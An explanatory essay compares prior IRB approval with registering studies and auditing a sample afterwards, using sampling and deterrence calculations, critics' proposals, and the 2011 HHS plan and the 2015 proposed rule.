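# Auditing research afterwards instead of approving it beforehand

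## How prior approval and sampled audits work

Under prior approval, a study may not begin until someone other than the researcher permits it. In the United States, federally funded research on people needs approval from a committee, except for some categories of low-risk work. The main alternative is auditing afterwards. The researcher files a short notice, starts work and keeps records, and an overseer later examines some of the studies and penalises researchers who broke the rules. Auditing lets research start sooner because nobody waits for a committee, but a study may do harm before an overseer examines it. The same choice comes up for experiments on dangerous pathogens and on AI systems.

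Most research audits on record examined studies that a committee had already approved, so they show what auditing adds to prior approval but offer only indirect evidence of what auditing could do in its place.

### Review boards and their three levels

The American rules date from 1974, when a series of highly publicised abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act. In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule. *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), a notice from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the history. The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, has the text as of June 2026. The rule may soon change. Gill (2026) reported in September that HHS had listed a forthcoming revision, in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*.

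An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that decides whether to approve a study. It has at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution, at least one who works mainly in science and at least one who works mainly outside science. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may provide information about it but may not take part in reviewing it. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give reasons, and the researcher may respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot allow one to proceed without the board's approval.

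To approve a study, the board must find that the design keeps risks to subjects as low as sound science allows, and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks whether the choice of subjects is fair, whether researchers will obtain informed consent, and whether they will monitor safety and protect privacy where appropriate. Boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as its effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. The review is about risks to the people in the study, a narrower concern than the danger to the public from a pathogen that might escape the laboratory.

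How much scrutiny a study gets depends largely on whether it poses more than minimal risk. Under the regulation, risk is minimal when the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Research that exceeds minimal risk goes to the full board, which meets to discuss the study and can approve it only by a majority vote of the members present.

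Some studies qualify for expedited review, in which the chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can approve a study without a meeting. Only the full board can refuse one. A study qualifies if it poses no more than minimal risk and uses only procedures on a published list. The HHS (1998) list includes saliva samples, magnetic resonance imaging without sedation, and many surveys and interviews. It also allows blood draws from healthy, non-pregnant adults who weigh at least 110 pounds, up to 550 ml in eight weeks and no more than twice a week. Even a listed survey does not qualify if leaked answers could expose people to prosecution, unless the researcher protects the data well enough to reduce that risk to minimal.

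The lightest level is exemption. The current rule has eight exempt categories, including ordinary classroom research, taste tests, anonymous surveys, some reuse of existing data, and brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as having them solve puzzles under different noise conditions. A few of these need a limited review by the board, mostly to check the privacy arrangements, and the rest need no review.

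The regulations don't say who decides that a study is exempt. Guidance from HHS, written for the pre-2018 version of the rule, advises institutions not to let researchers decide alone, since they have an interest in the answer, so many institutions have someone else check. But the same guidance allows a researcher to fill in a yes-or-no checklist, file it and begin at once, as long as the checklist leads to correct answers. The American system therefore already allows a version of "file and start" for research at its lowest level of risk.

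It is also prone to misclassification, where a researcher places a study in a lighter category than the rules allow, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose a researcher asks employees about their drug use, stores the answers next to their names with no board review of the privacy arrangements, and files the project as an anonymous survey. The study is exempt on paper, but the employees could lose their jobs if their answers leaked.

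### Judging a plan and judging conduct

A review board decides from documents before any subject has enrolled, so it has no conduct to judge. The criteria in the regulation mostly concern what researchers plan to do, such as seek consent and provide for monitoring. An auditor examines what happened, checking whether consent forms were signed, what doses the clinic gave, and what the data files on the server contain.

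Prior approval and audits can each miss problems that the other would catch. A board might approve a drug trial whose plan calls for weekly blood tests to detect liver damage, and the clinic might then skip half the tests. The plan was sound, so only someone who reads the clinic's records will find out. If the clinic instead follows its plan exactly but the plan sets the dose too high, a competent board could have stopped the trial beforehand. An auditor can spot the error too, but perhaps only after people have fallen ill. The time between a harmful event and its discovery by those responsible for oversight is called the detection lag, and it is a drawback of auditing afterwards.

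American boards have some control over how studies are conducted. The Common Rule in eCFR lets them observe a study or its consent process, or send a third party to do so. They must have procedures for deciding which projects need checking against sources other than the researchers. They can suspend a study that departs from their requirements or has led to unexpected serious harm. Studies that went to the full board generally need another review at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains, while expedited studies normally need no further review. But these provisions set no minimum share of studies that a board must inspect, and much of what a board learns about a running study comes from the researcher's own reports.

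### Registration, log, selection, sanctions

An after-the-fact regime has to do without the moment at which somebody can say no. Four parts take its place.

Before a study begins, the researcher registers it by sending the overseer a short notice, which is not a request for permission. In the plan that HHS suggested in 2011, the notice was about a page long. It names the person responsible and the category that the researcher claims for the study. Registration gives the auditor a list to sample from and puts on record a claim that may later prove false. Sampling from the list cannot find studies that were never registered.

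The log is a record made while the research runs, complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what the researcher did. Without one, an auditor has only the notice, and can check whether the study *as described* belongs in its category but not whether the description is true. In the drug-use survey above, the auditor would find the problem only by looking at the stored data. A log that the researcher can rewrite before the auditor arrives is little better than none, so it matters who holds it and whether later changes leave a trace.

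Auditors check only a sample of studies, because checking all of them would bring back most of the labour of prior approval. Random selection gives every study an equal chance of being audited. Risk-weighted selection is also random but gives riskier studies a higher chance. Auditors can also select a study for cause, after a complaint or a warning sign.

When an audit finds a violation, sanctions follow. The approval system already provides some of these. A board can withdraw its approval, and a federal department can restrict an institution's use of expedited review or attach conditions to the written assurance of compliance that the institution needs for federal support. The two federal sanctions fall on the whole institution, including colleagues who did nothing wrong. That gives the institution a reason to police its own staff, but it weakens the penalty for the person who broke the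 rules.

### What a sample can reveal

Suppose that researchers have registered 1,000 studies and that 20 of them are in the wrong category. Nobody knows the number 20; the auditor has time for 50 studies and picks them at random. Let v be the share of studies in violation and n the number of audits. Each audit has a chance of 1 − v of landing on a clean study, so the chance that all n do is about (1 − v) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one violation is whatever remains:

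1 − (1 − v)^n

With v = 0.02 and n = 50, this comes to about 64%. The formula treats each draw as independent, but an auditor would not audit the same study twice. Allowing for that raises the figure by less than one percentage point. To reach 95%, the auditor needs about 140 audits, nearly three times as many.

The 64% is only the chance of finding *at least one* of the 20 bad studies. On average, an audit of 50 finds one and misses the other 19. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every bad study they open. If they recognise only half, v in effect drops to 0.01 and the chance of finding any falls to about 39%. Poor logs therefore make each audit less informative and reduce the chance that the whole programme will reveal a problem.

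Unlike the other methods, a random sample can also estimate by itself how common violations are. Because every study has the same chance of selection, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the rate in the whole register. Any single estimate can still be imprecise. An auditor who finds one violation in 50 studies would estimate a rate of 2%, but by the usual 95% standard the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 11%. Finding no violations in 50 would still be compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

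Risk-weighted selection catches more violations, but the violation rate in the sample no longer directly estimates the overall rate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 studies look risky and contain 10 of the violations, while the other 900 contain the remaining 10. An auditor who splits the 50 audits evenly between the two groups has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, up from 64% with simple random selection. But on average, the sample will show a violation rate of about 5.6%, nearly three times the true rate, because half of it comes from the risky group. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each result according to the study's odds of selection, but only because the studies were still chosen at random with known odds.

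For-cause selection has no such remedy, because studies attract complaints only when somebody notices that something is wrong and knows whom to tell. If an office oversees 1,000 studies, investigates complaints about 30 and confirms 15, it learns that half of those complaints were sound but next to nothing about the other 970 studies. It may well have missed the worst kind of case, in which the subjects never knew they were in a study. A complaint is still a good reason to investigate a study, often a better one than random selection, but an overseer can't use complaints to judge how the system as a whole is doing.

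### What a penalty can deter

Auditing is also supposed to change what researchers do beforehand. Take a researcher who weighs costs and benefits coolly and is thinking of filing a study in too light a category. Let a be the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit of this study detects the violation, and F the penalty. The expected penalty is the product of the three, and it deters this researcher when

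a × d × F > the gain from cheating

The random scheme above audits 50 of 1,000 studies, so a is 5%. Assume that an auditor recognises four violations in five, so d is 80%. The researcher then has a 4% chance of being caught, and the penalty must be more than 25 times the gain. If the gain is six weeks saved by skipping the board, a ban on research would have to last more than 150 weeks, almost three years. With 200 audits, a ban of about 38 weeks would be enough.

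Raising F, for example through longer bans, can strengthen deterrence without adding to the auditor's working hours, but only up to a point. Committees hesitate to end a career over a paperwork violation, and a penalty deters little if nobody expects them to impose it. Fines are also limited by what the offender can pay, which matters most where the possible loss is catastrophic.

The split sample weights audits by risk, so a study that looks risky has a 25% chance of an audit and one that looks safe has less than 3%. The auditor judges the risk from the registration notice, which the researcher writes. Someone who disguises a risky study as a harmless one therefore escapes the board and also makes an audit much less likely. This is a good reason to keep some purely random audits in any scheme, even one that mostly audits risky studies.

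The inequality describes only people who know they are breaking the rules. A researcher who believes a study is exempt sees no gain from cheating and no penalty to fear, so a larger F won't change that researcher's decision, though it may lead nervous colleagues to send harmless studies to the board. If 15 of the 20 misclassified studies are honest mistakes, perfect deterrence prevents only the other five. In its guidance, HHS asks institutions to deal with both sources of error, researchers' conflicts of interest and their "lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations". Penalties work against conflicts of interest, but a clearer checklist or a phone call to someone who knows the rules will probably do more to correct a lack of knowledge.

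## What critics of review boards would put in their place

Most critics of review boards complain that boards delay harmless studies and spend their time on paperwork. They disagree about the remedy, and most of their proposals don't involve an auditor. Some want audits, but others would leave the courts to deal with harm, take away the board's veto, let researchers judge low-risk work themselves, or keep the board and make it faster.

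### Auditing conduct instead of plans

Klitzman and Appelbaum made the case for audits in *To Protect Human Subjects, Review What Was Done, Not Proposed*, published in *Science* in 2012. They argued that prior approval misdirects attention, because boards scrutinize the wording of protocols and consent forms, and researchers learn to perfect their applications rather than their dealings with subjects. After approval, researchers generally don't have to check whether subjects understood what they had agreed to.

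The two psychiatrists suggest that auditors use validated questionnaires to measure how well subjects understood the study and whether its procedures distressed them. A researcher who expected such a test would have a reason to try, for example, a shorter consent form and keep it if it worked. A shorter form might well work. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Simon Whitney, another critic of the boards, described an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna in which people who read a short consent form understood the experiment better than those who read a longer one, and were better at realising that the drug might be dangerous.

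Klitzman and Appelbaum would begin with minimal-risk research, building on a plan HHS put forward in 2011. Researchers would judge for themselves whether a study qualified, and the review board would audit some of the studies for abuse of that freedom. The plan did not say what should happen if an audit found abuse. Klitzman and Appelbaum would monitor the researcher more closely and perhaps require prior approval for that person's future studies.

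This is a mild sanction, since it returns the offender to the rules that most researchers work under now. In the earlier example, a cheat saves six weeks by skipping the board and runs a 4% risk of detection. If being caught means a six-week wait for approval of every later study, the expected delay exceeds the time saved only for someone who plans more than 25 later studies. Closer monitoring and embarrassment would add to the deterrent. The sanction makes more sense as a response to honest mistakes, because a board would then check the plans of a researcher who has already misread the rules.

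Researchers would also gain a right of appeal. Each board now in effect hears appeals against its own decisions, and it faces no penalty for an eccentric reading of the regulations. Klitzman and Appelbaum want the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the boards, to set up regional appeal boards. They expect appeals to work better after a study than before it, because the appeal board could consider what happened to the subjects rather than what someone feared would happen.

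The critics accept that prior approval may be desirable for studies with substantial risks and uncertain benefits. But if the first steps succeed, they would gradually extend auditing to riskier work, and they don't say where they would stop. They also reject the cautious alternative of adding audits to the present system, which many institutions have already done. Every study then still has to wait for a board, and the audit adds to the cost.

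### Lawsuits and public warnings

In *The New Censorship*, the law professor Hamburger (2004) objects to requiring permission at all, so a kinder or faster board would not meet his objection. Printers in seventeenth-century England needed a licensor's consent before they could print a book, and Hamburger reads the First Amendment to the US Constitution as forbidding the government to license speech or the press in that way. Much research on people consists of asking questions and publishing the answers. On his view, a professor who needs a board's permission to ask people about their political opinions needs a licence to speak.

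Hamburger would rely mainly on the ordinary law of negligence rather than on audits. An injured subject would sue, a court would examine what happened, and whoever was careless would pay damages. The law would treat researchers roughly as it treats journalists, though physicians who study their own patients would owe a higher duty of care. The government could still weigh risks beforehand when it decides which studies to fund, what its own scientists may do, and who may enter its prisons and military bases. It could also license the use of dangerous drugs, as long as the law did not single out researchers. A federally funded drug trial would therefore still need approval from someone other than the researcher.

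Negligence law also helps explain why universities send privately funded studies to their boards. A university that stopped doing so would worry that an injured subject's lawyer could argue that skipping the review was careless. Hamburger therefore expects universities to keep their boards even if a court strikes down the federal rule.

Richard Epstein, also a law professor, would let boards keep reading proposals but take away their power to veto any biomedical or behavioural study. A board could comment publicly on a proposal before people decided whether to enrol. Review would still come beforehand, but its only sanction would be public criticism. Researchers would no longer have to wait for permission, but the warnings would protect only subjects who see them and can act on them, which leaves out infants and many patients with dementia. Hamburger (2007), in *"Ingenious Arguments" or a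 Serious Constitutional Problem?*, found Epstein's criticism of the boards persuasive but disputed his view that they raise no serious constitutional problem.

### Trusting researchers with low-risk work

The American Association of University Professors, which defends academic freedom, would require a board's approval for research on autonomous adults only if the methods impose more than a minimal risk of physical or psychological harm. The researcher would decide whether they do. The association set out this position in *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013), after a subcommittee read 28 of the more than 1,100 responses to the 2011 plan. Many of the 28 complained that the list of exempt research was far too short and that someone other than the researcher had to confirm each exemption, and the association agreed.

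Researchers had more of this freedom before 1995, when HHS recommended that they not make the decision alone. According to the AAUP, the department was responding to public anger over newspaper reports of radiation experiments from the 1940s, not to any finding that researchers were judging risk badly. The AAUP also argues that most disagreements between researchers and boards will be about borderline cases, in which the board knows no more than the researcher.

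Under the AAUP's proposal, a university can bring a charge of misconduct if a researcher runs a riskier study under the exemption, whether knowingly or through a failure to see what they ought to have seen. Studies would be examined only for cause, which depends on someone noticing a problem. The AAUP also wants departments to keep records of their members' research and its impact on subjects, and it suggests that institutions publish yearly lists of projects, including those that needed no approval. An auditor could draw a sample from such lists, but the AAUP does not propose this.

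Research above minimal risk would still need prior approval, and arguably so would some lower-risk research on children, prisoners and other vulnerable people. If the board rejected a project, the researcher could appeal to the faculty grievance committee, which could overrule the board.

Under this proposal, the drug-use survey described earlier would not need the board's approval, but it might still need permission from the university's computer-security office. The AAUP would tell boards to ignore social harms such as a lost job, and it sees no reason to think that board members understand data security. It would not object, though, if a university required its own experts to approve researchers' data-protection plans in advance.

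### Abolition and repair

Carl Schneider, who teaches law and medicine at the University of Michigan, goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). He told Inside Higher Ed that the system is "virtually a model of how to regulate badly", and The Incidental Economist's *Should IRBs be dismantled?* reports that he concludes the boards should be scrapped altogether. Researchers would still answer to their employers, their funders and the general law, so abolition on its own comes close to Hamburger's reliance on lawsuits. It would also leave auditors without a register of studies to sample.

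*Research Censorship on Campus*, a review in New Rambler Review, accepts part of Schneider's remedy, agreeing that surveys and interviews of adults need no board. But it disputes part of his diagnosis. It finds it hard to see boards as government regulators, since universities appoint them, and blames university managers and their view of risk for turning boards into compliance committees.

Whitney's *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) is gentler on board members. According to the review on Astral Codex Ten, the book treats them as caught in a system that became stricter in the 1990s. The review estimates that the stricter system prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade, and that it causes tens of thousands of deaths by blocking life-saving studies. This criticism is of the boards' strictness, so it supports a return to more lenient boards at least as well as it supports audits.

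Recent proposals mostly try to reform the board. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) call for decisions within three weeks, deliberations open to the public, signed criticisms, and someone at every meeting to argue for the value of the science. Co-author Peggy Mason had hoped to study students who were struck by lightning on a hiking trip, to test whether lightning permanently alters nerve conduction. The students would be on campus only for a limited time, and approval never came. If the study counted as minimal risk, a rule that let her register it and start would have saved it.

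The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would let federally funded researchers choose any board that meets federal rules, so that slow boards lose business. In a trial of two flu vaccines, hospitals that accepted a central board's review got approval in 81 days on average instead of 121. IFP also found a study of stored samples from patients with a rare disease that waited two and a half years. Under IFP's proposal, researchers would still need permission before starting a study.

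The recent move closest to checking afterwards comes from the National Committee for Human Research Protections, made up mostly of former members of a federal advisory committee that HHS dissolved in 2025. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) describes its first project, a simpler administrative approval for minimal-risk studies that federal rules do not cover. Molly Klote, a former director of OHRP, told the newsletter that boards waste effort on such studies and should spend it on monitoring high-risk ones after approval. But an administrator would still have to approve each study before it began, and riskier studies would still go to the full board.

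### Whether auditors see more than boards do

Klitzman and Appelbaum argue that boards can only speculate about harm, and Hamburger likewise calls the harms hypothetical at the time of licensing. There is good evidence that boards speculate inconsistently. IFP cites a review of 52 studies that found wide variation in boards' judgements, even on identical protocols. Morris and colleagues cite an experiment in which Levari and others gave mock boards invented proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell, the reviewers kept flagging the same percentage, apparently because they widened their idea of what was unethical.

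Under the 2011 plan, though, auditors would mainly decide whether a study belonged in the minimal-risk category, and much of that judgement is as open to dispute after the study as before it. Klitzman and Appelbaum themselves point out that boards disagree about what minimal risk means, so a researcher and an auditor may differ without either being wrong, which would make it hard to justify punishing the researcher. The Levari experiment suggests that auditors, too, may start to penalise trivial violations as they find fewer serious ones each year.

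Judging a study by its outcome can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a researcher, with no good scientific reason, gives 50 people a drug that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring each of them. There is about a 95% chance that nobody is seriously injured. A careful trial of a valuable drug, meanwhile, might injure someone through bad luck. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the risk was reasonable when the study began, as a review board would, but already knowing how the study turned out.

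Audits would save researchers work only if they were rare or quick, because scrutiny after the event can also be burdensome. Morris and colleagues describe how Lee Jussim and a collaborator at Rutgers, who were studying academics' political views, went through three investigations in six months after somebody complained to the board about "biased" questions. They spent hours in meetings to prove that they had followed the protocol the board had approved.

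### When the harm has already happened

Defenders of prior approval argue that an audit does little for a subject who has already been injured. IFP recounts the death of Nicole Wan in a University of Rochester study in 1996, after staff accidentally gave her a lethal dose of lidocaine, an anaesthetic. An audit could have established the dose, but it would have helped only later volunteers.

It matters, though, whether "afterwards" means after the study begins or after it ends. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, which discusses Schneider's book, describes Dan Markingson, a 26-year-old with a psychotic illness. Researchers pressed him into a study of antipsychotic drugs although he was unable to consent, and they ignored concerns that he was getting worse. He killed himself in 2004. Federal rules already required board approval for drug trials, but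 that requirement did not protect him. An auditor who checked his consent while the trial was running might have.

Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard than audits. To win, a subject has to know about the harm, connect it to the study and prove that somebody was careless. Hamburger notes that research injuries have led to few lawsuits, and suggests that institutions may be paying compensation to protect their reputations. He also notes that negligence law ordinarily offers nothing for distress without physical injury, which he takes as a sign that such harm is too slight to justify licensing. But the rule can leave even a badly distressed subject without a remedy.

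The Tuskegee study shows how long abuse can last when researchers are not held accountable. From the early 1930s, researchers observed untreated syphilis in black men in Alabama. They told the men they were receiving free medical treatment, and did not give them penicillin when it became generally available. The study came under severe criticism only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. The men had no reason to sue because they believed doctors were treating them. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on the courts, but weaker evidence against registration and random audits, which those researchers never faced.

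Tuskegee is also awkward for defenders of boards, because an ethics committee had apparently reviewed it, according to a National Research Council report that Hamburger cites. Another committee had reviewed the Willowbrook study, in which researchers infected institutionalized children with hepatitis. Neither study stopped until the press reported on it. Hamburger concludes that a committee can be only as good as the principles of its time, but the same would be true of an auditor.

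Critics mainly reply that nobody has shown that boards prevent harm. Hamburger says that a large controlled comparison of similar studies with and without boards could have settled the matter in the 1960s, but the boards' advocates had little interest in one. It is too late for one now that boards are compulsory. The AAUP points out that in 2011 a presidential commission declared that the system protects subjects and, in the same report, called for research into whether it does. Klote told Report on Research Compliance (2025) that nobody had collected data on whether several changes in the 2018 revision of the Common Rule were working.

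The old figures Hamburger collects are suggestive but can be read in two ways. In a survey of 2,384 projects in the mid-1970s, 3% reported harmful effects. These affected 158 people, most of whom had trivial or temporary problems. In a 1979 survey, a quarter of board chairs said they had refused permission for a survey project because its questions were sensitive, yet fewer than 2% of the chairs of boards and sociology departments knew of a question that had done harm. The boards may have been blocking harmless surveys, or few questions may have done harm because the boards blocked the harmful ones.

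The evidence for boards is weak, but that does not favour any particular substitute, since nobody has run the comparison for audits either. The critics' more moderate remedies also leave out most of the research behind their largest numbers. The deaths that critics attribute to boards come mainly from delays to important clinical trials. IFP cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart-attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths, though it admits that nobody can assess such costs precisely. Trials of that kind exceed minimal risk, so the AAUP would leave them with the board, and so would Klitzman and Appelbaum at first. These two proposals would mostly free surveys, interviews and simple tests from prior approval. Boards probably prevent little harm in those studies, but ending the delays there would also save far fewer lives.

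### Tax returns and hospitals

Klitzman and Appelbaum support their argument with examples from other fields that check a small share of cases afterwards, though they concede that none is exactly comparable. Their most detailed example is tax. The US tax authority reviewed 1.1% of more than 140 million individual returns in fiscal year 2011, recovered over $55 billion, and spent about $5.5 billion on enforcement. Klitzman and Appelbaum add that audits encourage other taxpayers to comply.

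The analogy with tax audits holds for a misfiled study that hurt nobody, since the auditor corrects the record and the researcher takes more care. It fails as the risk rises, because a researcher can't undo damage to a subject's liver the way a taxpayer can repay what they owe with interest. Tax auditors can also compare a return with what employers and banks reported independently, and research auditors have no comparable check. An audit rate of 1.1% is also low for deterring anyone by penalties alone. Even if the auditor never missed a violation, the penalty would have to be more than 90 times the gain. Audits of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, resemble tax audits in that the government can reclaim an overpayment.

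Hospital accreditation is a different kind of check, in which accreditors approve a whole institution in advance against a set of standards and then trust it to treat patients without asking about each one. An association has offered similar voluntary accreditation for human research since 2001, but it examines an institution's whole system for protecting subjects, including the review board. The analogy would support letting accredited universities start low-risk studies without asking, but it offers little evidence about what would happen if anyone could register a study and begin.

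Both comparisons assume an overseer with enough staff, but the federal government already struggles to check the boards themselves. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that regulators have the resources to inspect only a small percentage of boards each year. Regulators rely largely on boards to report their own violations. OHRP, which would have to set up the regional appeal boards that Klitzman and Appelbaum wanted, has since lost its director and other staff in the 2025 layoffs. In *RFK Jr. Rips Away Protection Of Human Subjects In Medical Trials*, Goozner quotes the bioethicist Carl Elliott, who wants an alternative to the boards but fears that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has no replacement in mind.

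## The 2011 US proposal to register low-risk studies and audit a sample

On 26 July 2011, HHS published the plan that Klitzman and Appelbaum hoped to build on. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which a US agency uses to invite comments on its ideas before it drafts a rule. HHS asked the public more than 70 questions and allowed two months for answers. Critics had complained that boards spent so much time on minimal-risk studies that they had too little left for research that could seriously injure someone. HHS suggested that researchers register the lowest-risk studies and start work while their institutions audited a sample. The government never adopted this part of the plan.

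### Studies excused from review

HHS proposed to rename exempt research "Excused", because these studies would no longer be fully exempt from the rules. No board would review them, but researchers would have to meet new data-security standards and, in some cases, obtain consent. HHS would keep the six existing exempt categories but revise their criteria so that researchers could easily tell whether a study qualified.

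The largest change concerned surveys, interviews and educational tests. Under the rules in force in 2011, a survey was not exempt if the researcher recorded answers in a way that could identify people and a leak could expose them to prosecution or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. HHS proposed to drop that restriction for adults able to give legally valid consent. The employee drug-use survey from the earlier example would have qualified even with names stored beside the answers, so the researcher would have had no reason to pretend it was anonymous.

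Widening a category in this way removes some misclassification by definition, but the employees can still lose their jobs if the file leaks. HHS wanted to deal with leaks through security standards modelled on those for American health records. Researchers would have to encrypt electronic files, lock up paper ones, restrict access, record who opened the data and report breaches. Boards would stop judging the risk of leaks in any study. HHS doubted that board members had the right expertise and noted that most unauthorised disclosures of health information by researchers came from poor data security.

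The category would also have included some harmless experiments, such as those in which adults watch a video or solve puzzles and then answer questions. It would also have included most research on data or tissue collected for another purpose, even if the researcher kept the names. Research on existing data or tissue would not have qualified if the researcher planned to give people their individual results.

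Other parts of the plan were stricter than the existing rules. Researchers would need the donor's written consent to study leftover tissue, even if they could not tell whose it was, though a general consent could cover future studies. HHS also considered applying the Common Rule to all research on people at any American institution that received federal money for such work, whoever paid for the particular study. The register would then have included many studies that no federal rule yet covered.

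### Filing a page and starting work

The researcher would file a form of about one page with the institution or its board, giving details such as the principal investigator's name and the purpose of the study. The researcher could begin work as soon as the form was filed, unless the institution chose to read it and decided that the study did not qualify. HHS expected institutions to read only a small percentage of forms before work began. They could send a doubtful study to expedited review or, very rarely, to the full board. The new regulations would discourage a comprehensive review of every form, before or even after the study.

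Institutions would then audit what HHS called a "small but appropriate portion" of the excused studies. Federal rules already let exempt studies start without anyone's confirmation, yet many universities insisted on checking each one. HHS proposed the audits mainly to reassure these universities rather than to catch cheats. It hoped the results would show them how well they were complying, so that they would feel safe enough to stop checking every study. The audits need a random sample to show this.

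HHS proposed no penalty for a researcher who placed a study in the wrong category. It mentioned "additional enforcement tools" for data security but did not name them. A university could still discipline its own staff, and some researchers would be careful because they wanted to avoid embarrassment. But if the penalty F in the deterrence inequality is zero, more audits don't add any deterrence.

### What the form could reveal

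HHS wrote that most audits would involve only "a brief review of the registration form". This would expose some mistakes. If a form described interviews with 15-year-olds or a plan to draw blood, the auditor would see that the study did not belong in the category.

An auditor who read only the form would not discover that an interviewer had accepted 15-year-olds into a study registered for adults, or that the researcher had skipped the consent procedure. A short form might also leave out the facts needed to determine a study's category, and HHS asked whether one page would give institutions enough information to conduct the audits. In the earlier calculation, an auditor who recognised only half of the bad studies had a 39% chance of finding at least one in 50 audits. An auditor who read only the form might recognise fewer than half, and so have a lower chance.

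The registration form does not change after it is filed, so an auditor who reads it after the study has begun learns nothing that a clerk could not have learned beforehand. Klitzman and Appelbaum wanted auditors to examine how researchers had treated their subjects, but most of these audits would have judged a study's plan, as a board does, only later and for fewer studies. The proposal would have saved time, because researchers would not have waited for approval and most forms would have gone unread. But it would have given up the chance to examine researchers' conduct, which is the main advantage of checking afterwards.

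The random data-security audits HHS had in mind come closer to that advantage, since an auditor can hardly judge encryption without looking at how the researcher stores the files. HHS did not specify who at the institution would do the audits. It also asked whether people who analyse data stripped of identifiers, who would not otherwise have to register, should do so to let auditors check whether they had worked out who the subjects were.

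### The questions HHS left open

Question 19 raised the possibility of a short wait, perhaps a week, between filing and starting a study, so that institutions could look at the forms. If most audits would only involve rereading the form, an institution could draw its sample during that week and catch the same errors before anyone took part. But every study would start a week later, and a cautious university would be tempted to read every form within the week, which would amount to prior approval.

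In question 21, HHS asked whether to require audits, whether to set a minimum percentage, and whether institutions should select studies by some method other than random sampling. If 20 of a university's 1,000 studies are bad, auditing 1% of them gives about an 18% chance of finding any, compared with 64% at 5%, even if the auditor recognises every bad study. A percentage also works badly for small institutions. At the 5% rate, a college with 100 registered studies would audit five, and if two of the 100 were in the wrong category, it would have roughly a 10% chance of finding either. A national sample drawn from many institutions would estimate the error rate much better, but HHS proposed to leave the auditing to each institution.

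In Question 22, HHS asked whether audits would protect subjects well enough compared with a review beforehand. It also asked whether researchers had the objectivity and expertise to classify their own work, and whether audits might be more burdensome than the existing system. Elsewhere it asked whether surveys on emotionally charged topics, such as sexual abuse, should be excluded from the category, and when studies that deceive their subjects should qualify. The likely harm in these studies is distress, which an auditor reading the form months later can do nothing about.

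Nobody had the figures to answer question 22. HHS acknowledged in the same notice that federal agencies stored their reports of harm in separate databases and did not systematically collect the number of participants in each area of research. Without that number, a count of injuries is little help in judging how risky a type of study is. The department proposed to standardise the reports and considered a central database. These changes would probably have done more than the audits to show whether excused studies were hurting anyone.

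HHS also considered the opposite error, where a board demands more review than a study needs. It asked whether boards should have to report to OHRP when, for example, they required full-board review of a study that used only procedures on the published low-risk list. Audits of excused studies would miss this error, because a study that a board reviews unnecessarily never enters the register.

### Too lax for some, too heavy for others

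The federal agencies described the responses in their formal proposal for a new rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2015). Commenters wanted to know what registration would involve, though they did not necessarily oppose it. Some worried about letting researchers decide that their own work was exempt. Others would accept this if the study clearly belonged in an exempt category and the board knew the researcher's work well, a condition that would have helped established professors more than newcomers.

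Several institutions objected that registration would be an unnecessary burden because they already made researchers submit exempt studies, usually to an administrator who confirmed the exemption. According to the Federal Register account, researchers who ran exempt studies strongly opposed registration for a similar reason. Commenters also questioned the cost of retrospective audits and the need for them.

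Registration would have added work mainly at universities that also kept their old procedure, which weakens the institutions' objection. A university that read every exempt application could have read one in twenty instead, and HHS expected auditing a form to take about as much effort as the existing check. Some universities probably did mean to keep the old procedure, since they had adopted it without any federal requirement.

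Researchers who could already start an exempt study without telling anyone had a better case against registration, because for them the form was a small new duty. The requirement was also hard to reconcile with the argument for exemption. If interviews with adults carry almost no risk, as many social scientists argued and the American Association of University Professors largely agreed, it is not obvious why a university should keep track of them. One answer is that nobody had good evidence on the risk, and a register would at least have shown how many such studies there were. That reason supports registration as a way to gather evidence, but it would also support dropping the register if several years of audits found nothing wrong.

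### A decision tool in place of the audit

The 2015 proposal, which 16 departments and agencies issued together, dropped the word "Excused", the registration form and the audits. It would have placed some activities outside the rule, including oral history, journalism and certain low-risk surveys and interviews, with no administrative or board review. This largely satisfied researchers who wanted no oversight. Surveys that recorded sensitive answers with names attached would have been exempt, subject to privacy safeguards.

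The Federal Register notice proposed a web-based tool, which the agencies had yet to build, that would determine whether a study was exempt from a researcher's answers to questions about it. An institution that relied on the tool would have a "safe harbor", meaning that federal agencies would presume the result was correct as long as the answers were accurate. Using the tool would be voluntary, but the agencies expected that researchers would generally not be allowed to classify their own studies without it, because of the conflict of interest.

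Institutions would have had to record each exempt study's name, its investigator and the exemption category applied, and the tool's output would have met this requirement. An auditor could have sampled those records, but no institution would have had to conduct an audit. The agencies argued that their new system was more flexible than registration and would help ensure that researchers classified studies correctly.

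The safe harbour depended on accurate answers, but the agencies had removed the step where someone might have checked them. The agencies acknowledged in the Federal Register that the proposal did not address the conflict of interest created by researchers supplying the answers themselves. They asked whether a researcher could contrive answers to get an exemption, whether relying on the tool would reduce public trust in research, and whether to add an auditing requirement after all.

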